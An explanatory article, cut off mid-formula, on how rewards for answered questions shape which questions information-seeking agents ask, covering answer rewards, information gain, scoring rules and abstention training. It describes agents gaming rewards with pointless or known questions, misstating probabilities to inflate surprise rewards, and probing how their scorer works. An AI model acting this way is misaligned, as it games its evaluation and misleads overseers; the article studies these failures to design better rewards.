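# How rewards for answered questions shape what an information-seeking agent asks

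## What it means to reward an agent for getting answers

An information-seeking agent is a computer program that asks questions to help it do another job, such as finding its way through a building or choosing a treatment. The source of its answers is called the oracle, which may be a database, a person, another model, or a short program with complete information about a simulated room. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after some of them, and gradually does more of whatever brought higher rewards. The designer decides what the reward depends on. One simple option is to reward the agent whenever the oracle answers one of its questions, but the agent can then collect rewards by asking questions whose answers are of no use to anyone.

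*Ask Before You Act* (Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues, 2022) gives a small working example. An agent moves through a grid of rooms with coloured doors, looking for a green goal square. Before each move it puts a statement, such as "red door is closed", to an oracle that sees the whole map. The oracle replies "true" or "false", or "undefined" if the statement does not pick out exactly one object on the map, or "syntax error" if the grammar is broken. During training the agent received 0.2 for either "true" or "false", 0 for "undefined" and −0.2 for a syntax error. Apart from the penalty for bad grammar, this is a flat answer reward, meaning a fixed reward for every question that gets an answer, whatever the question. The part of the agent that wrote the questions received this reward on top of credit for reaching the goal.

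In AI safety, work on "oracles" usually concerns a different problem, namely what a powerful system might bring about through its answers. *Thinking Inside the Box* defines an Oracle AI as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, model the oracle as receiving the reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) considers a system that is rewarded for correct answers and can move a share price by forecasting it. In these works a person chooses the question and the system chooses the answer, so a bad incentive leads to false or manipulative answers. If the asker is rewarded instead, the oracle gains nothing from its answers, and a bad incentive affects which questions the asker chooses.

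### Why a designer would pay for answers

The obvious alternative is to reward the agent for succeeding at its task and let it work out which questions help. This is difficult because the reward is a single number that the agent receives only after a whole series of questions.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a language model on simulated patients. The model could request findings before committing to an action, with a small penalty for each request. The training method samples several attempts at the same case and reinforces those that score above the group's average, giving every word of an attempt the same credit. When only the final action counted, average reward often rose while the model moved towards asking one question and then acting. In the paper's illustrative case, a simulated patient with severe abdominal pain,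 the best possible policy gathers four findings before emergency treatment. The model trained only on outcomes committed to an action after one finding, while a model also rewarded for questions that reduced uncertainty reached the right action after four. The evidence on dangerous cases is limited because the test set included only two, but the improvement on moderate cases held across three training runs. Rewarding questions too heavily made the model ask too many.

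Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, measured how much useful searching goes unrewarded. Of the text an agent used to search, up to the first passage that contained the answer, between 38% and 51% was in attempts that later answered wrongly, so training discouraged searches that had worked. To explain this, they derive that, within a group of attempts at one question, the net credit for finding evidence is proportional to the difference in accuracy between the attempts that found it and those that did not. If five of ten attempts find the right passage, and three of those five answer correctly, as do three of the other five, the difference is zero and finding the passage receives no net credit. An agent that can often guess from memory therefore gets little encouragement to search. On one benchmark, accuracy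 rose with training while the share of correct answers based on retrieved evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%.

The same objection appears in work where the oracle is a user. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, decided against scoring only the finished text, arguing that this gives "sparse and often uninformative rewards", especially early in training, when useful questions are rare. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) adds a reward at each turn because a score at the end of a conversation cannot show which questions were good.

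An older experiment, *Asking for Knowledge* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), tests the remedy more directly. It put agents in grid worlds. In one task, Mary's toy is in one of several boxes, and opening the wrong box ends the game. An agent that could ask questions but got no reward for them ended up asking none, and succeeded at this task 49.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues' own agent received a bonus for each reply that added something new to its notes on the task, and it succeeded every time. It also had other advantages, including the notes themselves, so it is fairer to compare it with the same agent without the bonus. Removing the bonus lowered average success over five tasks from 99.8% to 74.1%. This is good evidence that some reward for asking can help, at least where the final reward is rare.

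A designer can instead penalize questions. *DialFRED* (2022), which concerns agents that carry out instructions, subtracts 0.05 for each question and 0.1 for an invalid one, and gives a reward of 1 for finishing the task. Ignoring a small penalty per step, a question increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. This rule is sensible for an agent that can already tell which questions help, but an agent at the start of training has to learn that from the final reward, which was the original difficulty.

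### How the payment goes wrong

Reward hacking means earning a reward as specified without achieving its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that steered a boat in the video game Coast Runners. The agent was meant to finish the race quickly, but it also received rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. The best policy under those rewards was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The learning algorithm worked correctly, and the fault lay in the rewards the designers chose. A flat reward for each answer resembles a reward for each green block, because both reward a step that usually accompanies progress but that the agent can repeat without making progress.

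Rewards along the way do not always have this effect. Krakovna and colleagues mention an exception for "potential-based" rewards, where, roughly, each reward equals the change in some score attached to the agent's situation. If the agent returns to where it started, so does the score, and the rewards cancel out. In *Visual Curiosity*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2018) rewarded a question-asking agent in much this way. The agent kept a record of the objects in a picture, and the reward for each question was the increase in the match between that record and the picture's true contents. Repeating a question earned nothing, and neither did asking an ambiguous or invalid one, because the record did not change. However, the designer needs the true contents to calculate the reward, and these are available in a simulator but often not outside one.

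Under a flat answer reward, the agent can go wrong in several ways that call for different remedies. It can ask known questions, whose answers it can already predict with near certainty, such as asking every turn whether the red door in front of it is red. It can also ask pointless questions, whose answers are new to it but don't help with anything the designer wants done. For example, the oracle in *Asking for Knowledge* will report where Tim's toy is even when the task concerns Mary's. Guo and colleagues, in *Learning to Query, Reason, and Answer Questions on Ambiguous Texts*, rule out both kinds by requiring that a good agent ask "only non-deducible, relevant questions".

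In stress-testing, the agent asks questions to find out how the oracle or its scoring behaves or fails. It might send one question in ten wordings to see which the oracle's program accepts, or look for the point at which "undefined" replies begin. This is useful to a designer who is hunting for bugs, but it doesn't serve one who wanted to learn about the world, and the agent may end up with a list of wordings that reliably earn reward.

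Under-asking is the opposite failure, in which the agent learns not to ask questions it needs answered, as the agent without a bonus did in the grid worlds. Fixes for the other faults can cause it. A penalty per question discourages necessary questions as well as pointless ones and ones whose answers the agent already knows. Rewarding only new information removes the incentive to ask questions with known answers, but not the incentive to ask pointless ones. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a version of this called "open-question reward hacking", in which a model gets an information reward for generic questions that draw long replies but no facts the task requires. Even a bonus for information that is both new and related to the task may not be enough. In *Asking for Knowledge*, Liu and colleagues report that in their richer, text-based games the agent sometimes kept asking different questions to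 exploit this bonus.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's questions which fault it has. Murphy and colleagues read their agent's dialogues and found that most of its questions were about the "green goal", the one object present on every map. They explain this as a way of avoiding the penalty for asking about absent objects, but the rewards they list give 0 for such questions, so the agent was avoiding missing a reward of 0.2. These questions may not have been wasted, though, because the goal's direction is useful to know and changes as the agent moves.

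In one test on a larger map, the agent scored 0.711 on average, against 0.202 for an agent that could not ask. With an oracle that gave random replies, it still scored 0.565. About seven-tenths of its advantage over the agent that could not ask therefore remained without reliable answers, which suggests that the content of the answers accounted for the smaller part of that advantage. This fraction is rough because the results varied widely over the seven runs and the agents kept learning during the test.

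### Measuring what an answer is worth

To do better than a flat reward, a designer needs a way to measure how good a question is. Suppose the agent may open only one of two boxes. One holds a prize worth 10, and the other is empty.

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is. For a matter X with possible states x, it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. If each box is equally likely to hold the prize, the entropy is 1 bit. If the agent gives the left box a probability of 0.99, it is about 0.08 bits.

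Information gain is the expected fall in entropy after the answer to a question q, where a runs over the possible answers:

IG(q) = H(X) − Σ p(a) H(X | a)

Asking a reliable oracle which of two boxes is right gains the agent 1 bit if both boxes are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if the agent already gives one box a probability of 0.99. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016) give the game of 20 Questions as an example in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*. The player collects at most 20 bits, enough to single out one item from 1,048,576.

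*Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) instead defines the gain as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's beliefs have moved, and equates this with the fall in entropy. The two are equal on average over the possible answers but can differ for a single answer. For example, a surprising reply that lowers the probability the agent gives a hypothesis from 0.99 to 0.5 produces a large divergence, yet entropy rises.

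Information gain depends on what the designer chooses as X. The result of an unrelated coin toss gives 1 bit of information about the coin but none about the boxes. If the reward counts information about anything, it rewards the agent for learning the result of the coin toss, just as it does for learning where the prize is.

Value of information avoids this by looking at the decision the agent has to make. *ECHO* (2026), a paper on training agents to ask useful questions, traces the problem of choosing what evidence to gather back to work by Howard in 1966. The value of a question is how much better the agent's later decision d is expected to be with the answer than without it, where U is the payoff:

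VOI(q) = Σ p(a) max E[U(d) | a] − max E[U(d)]

with each maximum taken over the available decisions. At a belief of 0.5, the agent expects 5 from opening either box and 10 if it learns the answer first, so a certain answer is worth 5. At a belief of 0.99 it already expects 9.9, and the answer is worth 0.1. The coin toss is worth 0.

An answer can also give the agent relevant information and still have no value. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of the left box and the oracle is right only 80% of the time. If the oracle names the right box, the agent's belief in the left box drops to about 69%, so it still opens the left box. The question yields about 0.1 bits of information on average, but it has no value because no reply would change the agent's choice.

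A proper scoring rule is a tool for a related job, that of getting honest probabilities out of whoever states them. Armstrong and O'Rourke define it as a score S(F, o), for a quantity F and a stated value o, whose expectation is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Their common example is

S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

Let F be 1 if the prize is in the left box and 0 if it is not, and let the agent believe "left" with probability 0.7. Stating 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.21. Stating 1 gives −0.30, and stating 0.5 gives −0.25, so the honest statement scores highest.

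Such a rule makes honest reporting the best strategy on any given question, but it does not ensure that the question is a good one. If the agent chooses its own questions and must state a probability before each answer, its expected score is −0.25 when its probability is 0.5 and about −0.01 when it is 0.99, so it scores best on questions whose answers it already knows. Bachman and colleagues instead rewarded their agent for the improvement in its score from before the answer to after it, which leaves little reward for asking such questions. They used a logarithmic score, for which the expected improvement for an agent with accurate beliefs equals the information gain. However, if the coin is among the things the agent has to predict, asking about the coin toss still earns a full bit.

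## A worked example with values for answered, undefined and wrong answers

A single hypothetical example, with invented numbers, makes these incentives easier to compare. The example uses the same two boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 10. Before choosing which box to open, the agent can ask an oracle one of four yes-or-no questions, and the oracle replies "yes", "no" or "undefined".

| Question | Wording | Agent's belief in "yes" | How often the oracle answers |
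|---|---|---|---|
| K (known) | Is the door in front of me red? | 0.99 | always |
| U (useful) | Is the prize in the left box? | 0.5 | 80% of the time |
| N (noise) | Did a coin tossed in another building land heads? | 0.5 | always |
| P (paradox) | Is your answer to this question "no"? | none | never |

The oracle cannot answer P truthfully, because "yes" would mean that it had answered "no", and "no" would mean that it had not. It fails on U at random, so the agent learns nothing about the prize from an "undefined" reply to U. The agent knows everything in the table and asks the question with the highest expected reward. A real agent would have to learn these figures by trial and error.

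Only question U helps the agent choose a box. An agent that guesses expects 5. An agent that asks U finds the prize 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. U is therefore worth 4, and the other questions are worth 0. The designer wants a payment rule that ranks U first.

### Paying by the type of reply

The closest published scheme is from Murphy and colleagues. The top row of the next table, the flat answer reward, is their scheme without the penalty for syntax errors and with the other rewards multiplied by five. The other rows change the answer values, which are the rewards for each type of outcome.

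| Payment | K | U | N | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for an answer, 0 for "undefined" | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for an answer, −1 for "undefined" | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 for an answer, −4 for "undefined" | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 for an answer, 1.5 for "undefined" | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 if the agent predicted the answer correctly, −1 if not | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the flat reward, the agent has no reason to ask U while K or N is available, because U is the only sensible question that can fail. A penalty d for each undefined answer deters P, and even a tiny penalty is enough if the agent can stay silent and earn 0. But the penalty also makes K more attractive relative to U, since U then earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2d while K still earns 1. At d = 4, asking U is no better than staying silent. In general, a question is worth asking only if the chance of an answer is above d/(1 + d). With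 a penalty of 1, the agent gives up every question that the oracle answers less than half the time, however much the answer would help.

A real penalty for undefined answers would also have made Murphy and colleagues' agent even more prone to ask about the green goal, since a well-formed question about it always gets an answer.

A designer might instead reward undefined answers, either to make up for the risk in asking U or to encourage the agent to explore the limits of what the oracle knows. If an undefined answer earns 0.5, U rises to 0.9, which is still less than K. If it earns 1, all four questions earn the same. Above 1, U overtakes K, but P overtakes both. No setting works, because a question that the oracle answers with probability s earns

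s·a + (1 − s)·u

where a is the value of an answer and u the value of an undefined one. This is a straight line in s, so it is highest at one of its ends, and U, with s = 0.8, is never the single best question. Nor does the designer get a map of the oracle's limits, since the agent can earn the most by repeating one paradox.

The designer can also penalize wrong answers, but "wrong" could refer to a mistake by the oracle or by the agent. Suppose first that the oracle gets one in ten of its answers to U wrong and never errs on K or N. Asking U then gets a correct answer 72% of the time and a wrong one 8% of the time. If a wrong answer has a reward of -1, the expected reward for asking U is 0.64, compared with 0.8 when nobody checks the answers. The agent loses reward for a mistake it did not make, and it can avoid the loss only by asking questions that the oracle gets right. That could be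 useful if the agent has several sources and should learn which to trust. However, someone must know the right answers to apply the penalty, and a designer who knew where the prize was would not need the agent to ask.

If the oracle might be broken, the agent can legitimately test it by asking a known question such as K, because a "no" would be a strong sign that something was wrong. A rule that banned known questions would prevent this harmless stress-testing.

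If the penalty applies to the agent's own mistakes, the agent has to predict each answer before it arrives, as in the last row of the table. It then earns 0.98 from K and nothing on average from the other questions, so K is the only question worth asking. Murphy and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding a reply of "false" as much as "true". Their agent's questions are statements, so a reply of "false" is in effect a failed prediction. If only "true" had earned a reward, the agent would have done best by stating things it already knew.

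### Paying for surprise

All these rules favour K because they ignore how much the agent learns. Suppose instead that the agent states a probability for each answer before it asks, and that its reward is the surprise of the answer that arrives:

−log₂(probability the agent gave to that answer)

An undefined answer gives no reward. If the agent states its real beliefs, its expected reward is the entropy of the question multiplied by the chance of an answer. This is 0.08 bits for K, 0.8 for U and 1 for N. The agent now gains almost nothing by asking K, the known question, but its best choice is N, the coin toss. Some idealised agents that are rewarded for information have the same weakness. Even with a perfectly reliable oracle, U would only match N.

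If "undefined" also counts as a surprise, the agent faces three possible replies to U, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the expected surprise is 1.52 bits. U now beats the coin toss, though for a poor reason, since 0.72 of those bits come from uncertainty about whether the oracle would answer at all. A useless question to which "yes", "no" and "undefined" are equally likely replies would earn 1.58 bits. The agent would therefore do best to stress-test the oracle's program with questions it may or may not accept.

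The larger problem is that the agent controls the probabilities it states. Suppose it is 99% sure that the answer to K is "yes" but gives "yes" a probability of 0.01. It will almost certainly hear "yes", and its reward for this supposed surprise is 6.64 bits. Its expected reward is

0.99 × 6.64 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits

compared with 0.08 for an honest statement. If the rules allow only probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the same trick earns 3.3 bits on N and 2.7 on U. K is therefore the most profitable question again, because the agent knows which answer to call unlikely. Without a limit on the stated probabilities, there is no limit on the reward either.

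This happens because the surprise reward is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) includes the logarithmic score among the strictly proper rules, under which an agent gets the highest expected score only by reporting its true probabilities. With the sign reversed, reporting them gives the lowest expected reward. If training adjusts the agent's stated probabilities to increase reward, any small error in them will tend to grow, even if the agent has no plan to deceive.

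Rewarding an agent for improving its forecast, as Bachman and colleagues did, has the same weakness if the agent can choose its first forecast. It can assign a probability of 0.01 to an answer it is already sure of, raise that to nearly 1 when the answer arrives, and receive a reward of about 6.6 bits for learning almost nothing.

### Why a better formula does not help

One might hope for some other formula that rewards uncertainty and keeps the agent honest. Let S(q, 1) be the reward when the agent states a probability q for "yes" and the answer is "yes", and S(q, 0) the reward when the answer is "no". An agent whose real belief is p expects

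p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0)

For any fixed statement q, this is a straight line in p. The agent picks the statement with the highest expected reward at its own belief, so the best it can expect, G(p), follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines. G is therefore convex, meaning that its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them.

Gneiting and Raftery prove the connection in both directions, extending results from the 1950s and 1970s. A scoring rule is proper only if its expected score under honesty is convex, and any suitable convex function G produces a proper rule. For yes-or-no questions the rule is

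S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)·G′(p)

S(p, 0) = G(p) − p·G′(p)

where G′ is the slope of G. Choosing G(p) = −2p(1 − p), for example, gives rewards of −2(1 − p)² for "yes" and −2p² for "no". This is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts and twice the squared-error score described earlier. An honest agent expects −0.5 at a belief of 0.5 but only about −0.02 at 0.99 or 0.01. The logarithmic score has the same shape, with −1 bit in the middle and −0.08 bits near the ends. Adding a constant can make all these rewards positive, but it leaves the middle the lowest point.

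Other convex functions need not be symmetrical, but they all face the same limit. A belief of 0.5 is halfway between 0.01 and 0.99, so

G(0.5) ≤ ½·G(0.01) + ½·G(0.99)

An uncertain question therefore cannot earn more than both of the nearly certain ones. The agent can easily produce a question with a belief of 0.01 by reversing K to ask whether the door is some colour other than red. The known question, in one wording or the other, earns at least as much as the coin toss.

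The limit still holds when "undefined" is a possible reply, because Gneiting and Raftery's result covers any finite number of outcomes. The agent's beliefs about the reply to U are 0.4 for "yes", 0.4 for "no" and 0.2 for "undefined". Those are exactly the beliefs it would have if it drew K with probability 0.4, the reversed K with probability 0.4 and P with probability 0.2. By convexity,

G(U) ≤ 0.4·G(K) + 0.4·G(reversed K) + 0.2·G(P)

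so U cannot earn more than all three of the others. The fixed answer values are a special case in which the reward ignores what the agent states. This is why no adjustment of the penalties could put U first.

The argument also holds when the agent doesn't state probabilities. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) derive convexity for any scheme in which a person or program reports private information and, for each possible report, its expected reward is a straight-line function of that information. Their model includes auctions as well as forecasts, and they extend it to reports that contain only a summary, such as an average. A designer therefore gains nothing by asking the agent for something simpler, such as whether it is unsure, because if "I don't know" earns a bonus, an agent that does know will say it too.

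There is one exception, though it is of little use here. *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) shows that a designer can make the expected reward follow any continuous pattern if no belief the expert might hold is a mixture of the other possible ones. Fang and colleagues wanted to pay experts according to how much their reports were worth, so that an expert would do the research only when its value exceeded its cost. Convexity mostly helps with this, since it tends to mean higher rewards for experts who know more.

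For a yes-or-no question, this leaves at most two possible beliefs. Suppose the agent's probability of "yes" can be 0.5 or 0.99, and it earns 2.02 if the answer is "no" and loses 0.02 if it is "yes". It then expects to earn 1 at a belief of 0.5 and about 0 at 0.99. This is a bet on "no", although it looks like a reward for ignorance. If the agent reverses the wording of K, it is 99% sure that the answer will be "no", and it expects about 2. The exception therefore fails if the agent can choose its own wording. Fang and colleagues show that the exception covers many standard families of distributions for numerical answers, but the designer would still have to be sure that the agent's beliefs stayed within the chosen family.

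A reward for uncertainty therefore needs a measure of ignorance that the agent does not control. This could be a record of the answers it has already received or a separate predictor, such as the frozen model used in some work on language models that write their own questions. Suppose the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for K and 0.5 for U and N, and the agent's reward is how surprising the answer is under those probabilities. The expected rewards are again 0.08, 0.8 and 1. The agent can no longer gain by misreporting, because it reports nothing.

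But the coin toss is still the best choice, and the agent has new ways to collect reward. With a predictor that never learns, the answer to U is just as surprising the second time the agent asks. Such a predictor will also be wrong about some things. If it gives a probability of 0.01 to something the agent knows is true, the agent can get 6.6 bits of reward by asking about it. Under this rule, the agent gets more reward for finding the predictor's mistakes than for finding the prize.

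### Costs, repeats and what the agent learns about its scoring

How well a cost per question discourages waste depends on the reward it is subtracted from. With the flat reward and a cost of 0.9, K and N still earn 0.1 each, while U loses 0.1. Any cost high enough to make K unprofitable also makes U unprofitable. With a separate predictor, a cost of 0.1 makes K unprofitable, while U still earns 0.7. The coin toss, N, still earns the most, at 0.9.

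The designer could also reward each question only once. This stops the agent from asking K every turn, but it can still ask whether the door is blue, whether the wall is grey, and so on. If there are 20 such facts in view, it can collect a total reward of 20 before it needs to ask U. It may also be able to reword an old question so that it counts as new.

Liu and colleagues made it harder to earn bonuses by rewording questions because they checked the replies instead. Their agent's notes start with the task instruction, and each reply joins any earlier notes with similar enough wording. The agent receives its bonus only if the reply joins the group containing the instruction and was not already in it. Asking the same thing in ten ways earns nothing extra if the oracle gives the same reply each time. However, this test of relevance is crude because it relies on similar wording. In a task about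 finding Mary's toy, a new fact about Mary might qualify even if it doesn't help to find the toy.

Liu and colleagues saw their agent exploit the bonus in text-based cooking games by asking question after question, but it still did better than an agent with no reward for asking. *Asking for Knowledge (AFK)* reports success rates of 85.1% with the bonus and 73.5% without it in games that required one ingredient, and 61.9% and 13.7% in games that required two. When the agent also had to cut two ingredients, every version failed every time. The bonus was only one of several differences between the agents, but exploiting it evidently did not cancel out the benefits of the whole design.

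Encouraging variety is a weaker version of the same remedy. Murphy and colleagues' training included a term that favoured a wider spread of words, to make the questions more diverse, but most of the questions were still about the green goal.

Rules against repeats also make stress-testing more valuable. If the agent has used up its 20 known facts and thinks a new wording has a 50% chance of getting past the check for repeats, trying it has an expected value of about 10, because success would let the agent ask about all 20 facts again. This is the same value-of-information calculation as for the boxes, except that the agent is uncertain about how its reward works. The answers it gets while testing may be useless to everyone else. In an extreme recent case, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in August that agents in an evaluation had acted mainly to learn how the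 scorer worked.

Keeping the scoring secret does not remove this incentive and may increase it, since the agent then has more to learn. But information has no value to the agent if it would not change what the agent does. If asking the useful question already earns the agent the most, and no trick could earn it more, learning more about the scoring will not help it. The designer's best protection against stress-testing is therefore a scoring rule under which U earns the most.

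### Paying for a matter the designer has chosen

Under one such rule, the designer rather than the agent chooses the subject. The designer picks a statement X, here "the prize is in the left box", and uses a proper scoring rule to reward the agent for its final forecast of whether X is true. The agent can still ask the oracle anything, but only answers that give information about X improve its forecast.

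The LessWrong post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* works out what an answer is worth under this arrangement. LMSR stands for logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula for running a prediction market in which a sponsor subsidises the forecasts. If the score is b times the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, a forecaster expects −b·H(X) before learning an answer Y and −b·H(X | Y) afterwards. The expected profit from learning Y is the difference:

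b·(H(X) − H(X | Y)) = b·I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which equals the information gain about X. The sponsor is therefore paying a fixed price b for each bit of information about X, and the post suggests that b should reflect how important the matter is.

In the example, U earns 0.8b and the other three questions earn nothing. The agent also has no reason to misreport, provided that the designer fixes the starting forecast at 0.5 instead of letting the agent choose it. The same convexity that ruled out a reward for ignorance ensures that learning about X never lowers the expected score, because an answer moves the agent's belief from 0.5 towards 0 or 1, where G is higher. As Fang and colleagues note, the statistician David Blackwell used this kind of convex function to rank experiments by the value of the beliefs they lead to.

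The rule works only if the designer knows in advance which matter is important and somebody can establish the truth about it later. Opening the box shows where the prize was, but in an open-ended research task the designer may rely on the agent to find the important questions. The rule also rewards information that changes no decision, as with the earlier agent that was already 90% sure of the left box.

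### Paying only for the task

If the agent's only reward is the prize, U is worth 4 and the other questions are worth nothing. Even a small penalty per question then stops the agent from asking K, N or P, while U stays worthwhile until the penalty reaches 4. Answers that would not change the agent's choice earn nothing. For an agent that already knows how to use what it learns, this is the best of the rules considered here.

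An agent early in training does not know how to use the oracle's answers. If it opens a box at random whatever the oracle says, asking U wins it no more prizes than asking K. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, every question appears to lose 0.1, so training discourages all questions before the agent has learned to act on a reply, and the agent ends up asking too little. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem, in which the agent must learn both to ask and to use the answer before it sees a substantial reward.

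The gap grew on combined tasks, such as finding a toy in a box while avoiding a dangerous tile. On five of the six pairs of tasks, the agent with the bonus succeeded at least 90% of the time. On four of those five, the agent that could ask but earned nothing for it never succeeded more than 0.6% of the time. But both agents scored 0 on the sixth pair, and on combinations of three tasks the agent with the bonus succeeded at most 4.8% of the time.

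The two kinds of reward can also be combined, so that the agent can earn the prize and a flat reward r for an answer. If it can ask only one question, U is worth 4 + 0.8r and K is worth r, so U is worth more as long as r is below 20. A small flat reward therefore gives a beginner a reason to ask without changing which question is best in the end. The risk returns if the agent can ask without limit, because it can ask U once and then keep asking K.

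Murphy and colleagues' design limits that risk in two ways. The agent asks exactly one question before each move, and the part of the agent that chooses the moves receives no reward for answers, so it gains nothing by wandering to collect more of them. The answer reward was also small. In the learning signal for questions, they multiplied the 0.2 for each answer by 0.25, so an answer added 0.05, while the return from reaching the goal, which could approach 1, counted in full. When they moved the agent to the larger map, they stopped rewarding answers and kept only the penalty for bad grammar. Its high score there therefore did not depend on continued rewards for answers.

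It is still unclear whether the agent used the replies. Murphy and colleagues saw it ask whether the goal was to the south, receive "true" and turn south, but in other cases its next move seemed unrelated to the answer. They suggest that it may have stored some answers for later. To link answers to actions, they considered adding a reward for the mutual information between each question and the action that followed, but dropped it because it took too much computation. This reward might not have solved the problem, because its formula measures how much the action depends on the question and leaves the answer implicit. An agent that asked "green goal is south" and then went south regardless of the reply would score well.

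## Paying the answerer for correct answers

So far the oracle has not been rewarded or penalized for its answers. In practice, many oracles are language models trained with rewards, usually for answering correctly. Such an oracle must choose between answering and saying "I don't know", and its reward determines how sure it should be before it answers.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L. An oracle that would be right with probability p expects

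p − (1 − p)·L

from answering. This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). A designer who wants answers only above some confidence t should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. An oracle that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from answering, which is more than the 0 from abstaining, so it answers. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it does better to abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this threshold to work by Chow in 1970.

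The same rule can take other forms. A designer can give 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which changes only the scale. *TIAR* (2026) describes a scheme by Wu and colleagues in which abstaining earns 2t − 1. If right and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, the threshold is again t.

### Why models guess

If wrong answers aren't penalized, the threshold is zero and any guess is better than not answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models confidently state plausible falsehoods. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so without a penalty it scores slightly more on average than "I don't know". With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer,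 it would lose almost 3 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version they published in *Nature* in April 2026, tests this proposal on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When only accuracy counted and the question did not mention the scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every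 score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

However, stating the rule did not make the models follow it. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than three-quarters of the answers they chose to give were right. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

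Kalai and colleagues also give an example of how accuracy can mislead someone choosing between models. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

### Training models to abstain

The penalty can also be used in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, was tested on factual questions with retrieved documents. Under a reward that treated abstaining as an error, it got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Under the three-way reward, it abstained on 24.0% of questions, while wrong answers fell by about 20 points to 19.4% and right answers fell by about 4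 points to 56.6%. On a subset so hard that almost no method got any answers right, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a*, the threshold is (1 + *a*)/2. The scores in the last two columns below follow from Wei and colleagues' percentages.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
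|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they score the models by right answers minus wrong ones. This sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, which is the penalty that a reward of 0 trains for. At a penalty of 3, the model trained with the matching threshold of 0.75 scores highest, and it is the only one of the three that scores better than never answering. At a penalty of one-third, the model trained with a reward of 0 still slightly beats the one trained with the matching reward of −0.5, so the match is imperfect, but the rule evidently moved the model in the intended direction. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise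 reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Other researchers had worse results with the same three rewards. *KARL* (2026) reports that the model abstained too much early in training and never recovered. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same question, so when the other attempts are all wrong, abstaining scores best and the model does more of it. Once every attempt is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and the model stops learning.

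Che and colleagues show that this can happen even with questions the model could answer. In their analysis, the model answers with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Training usually also includes an "anchor", a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. For a single question, v changes at the rate

σ′(v)·[m − β(v − v₀)]

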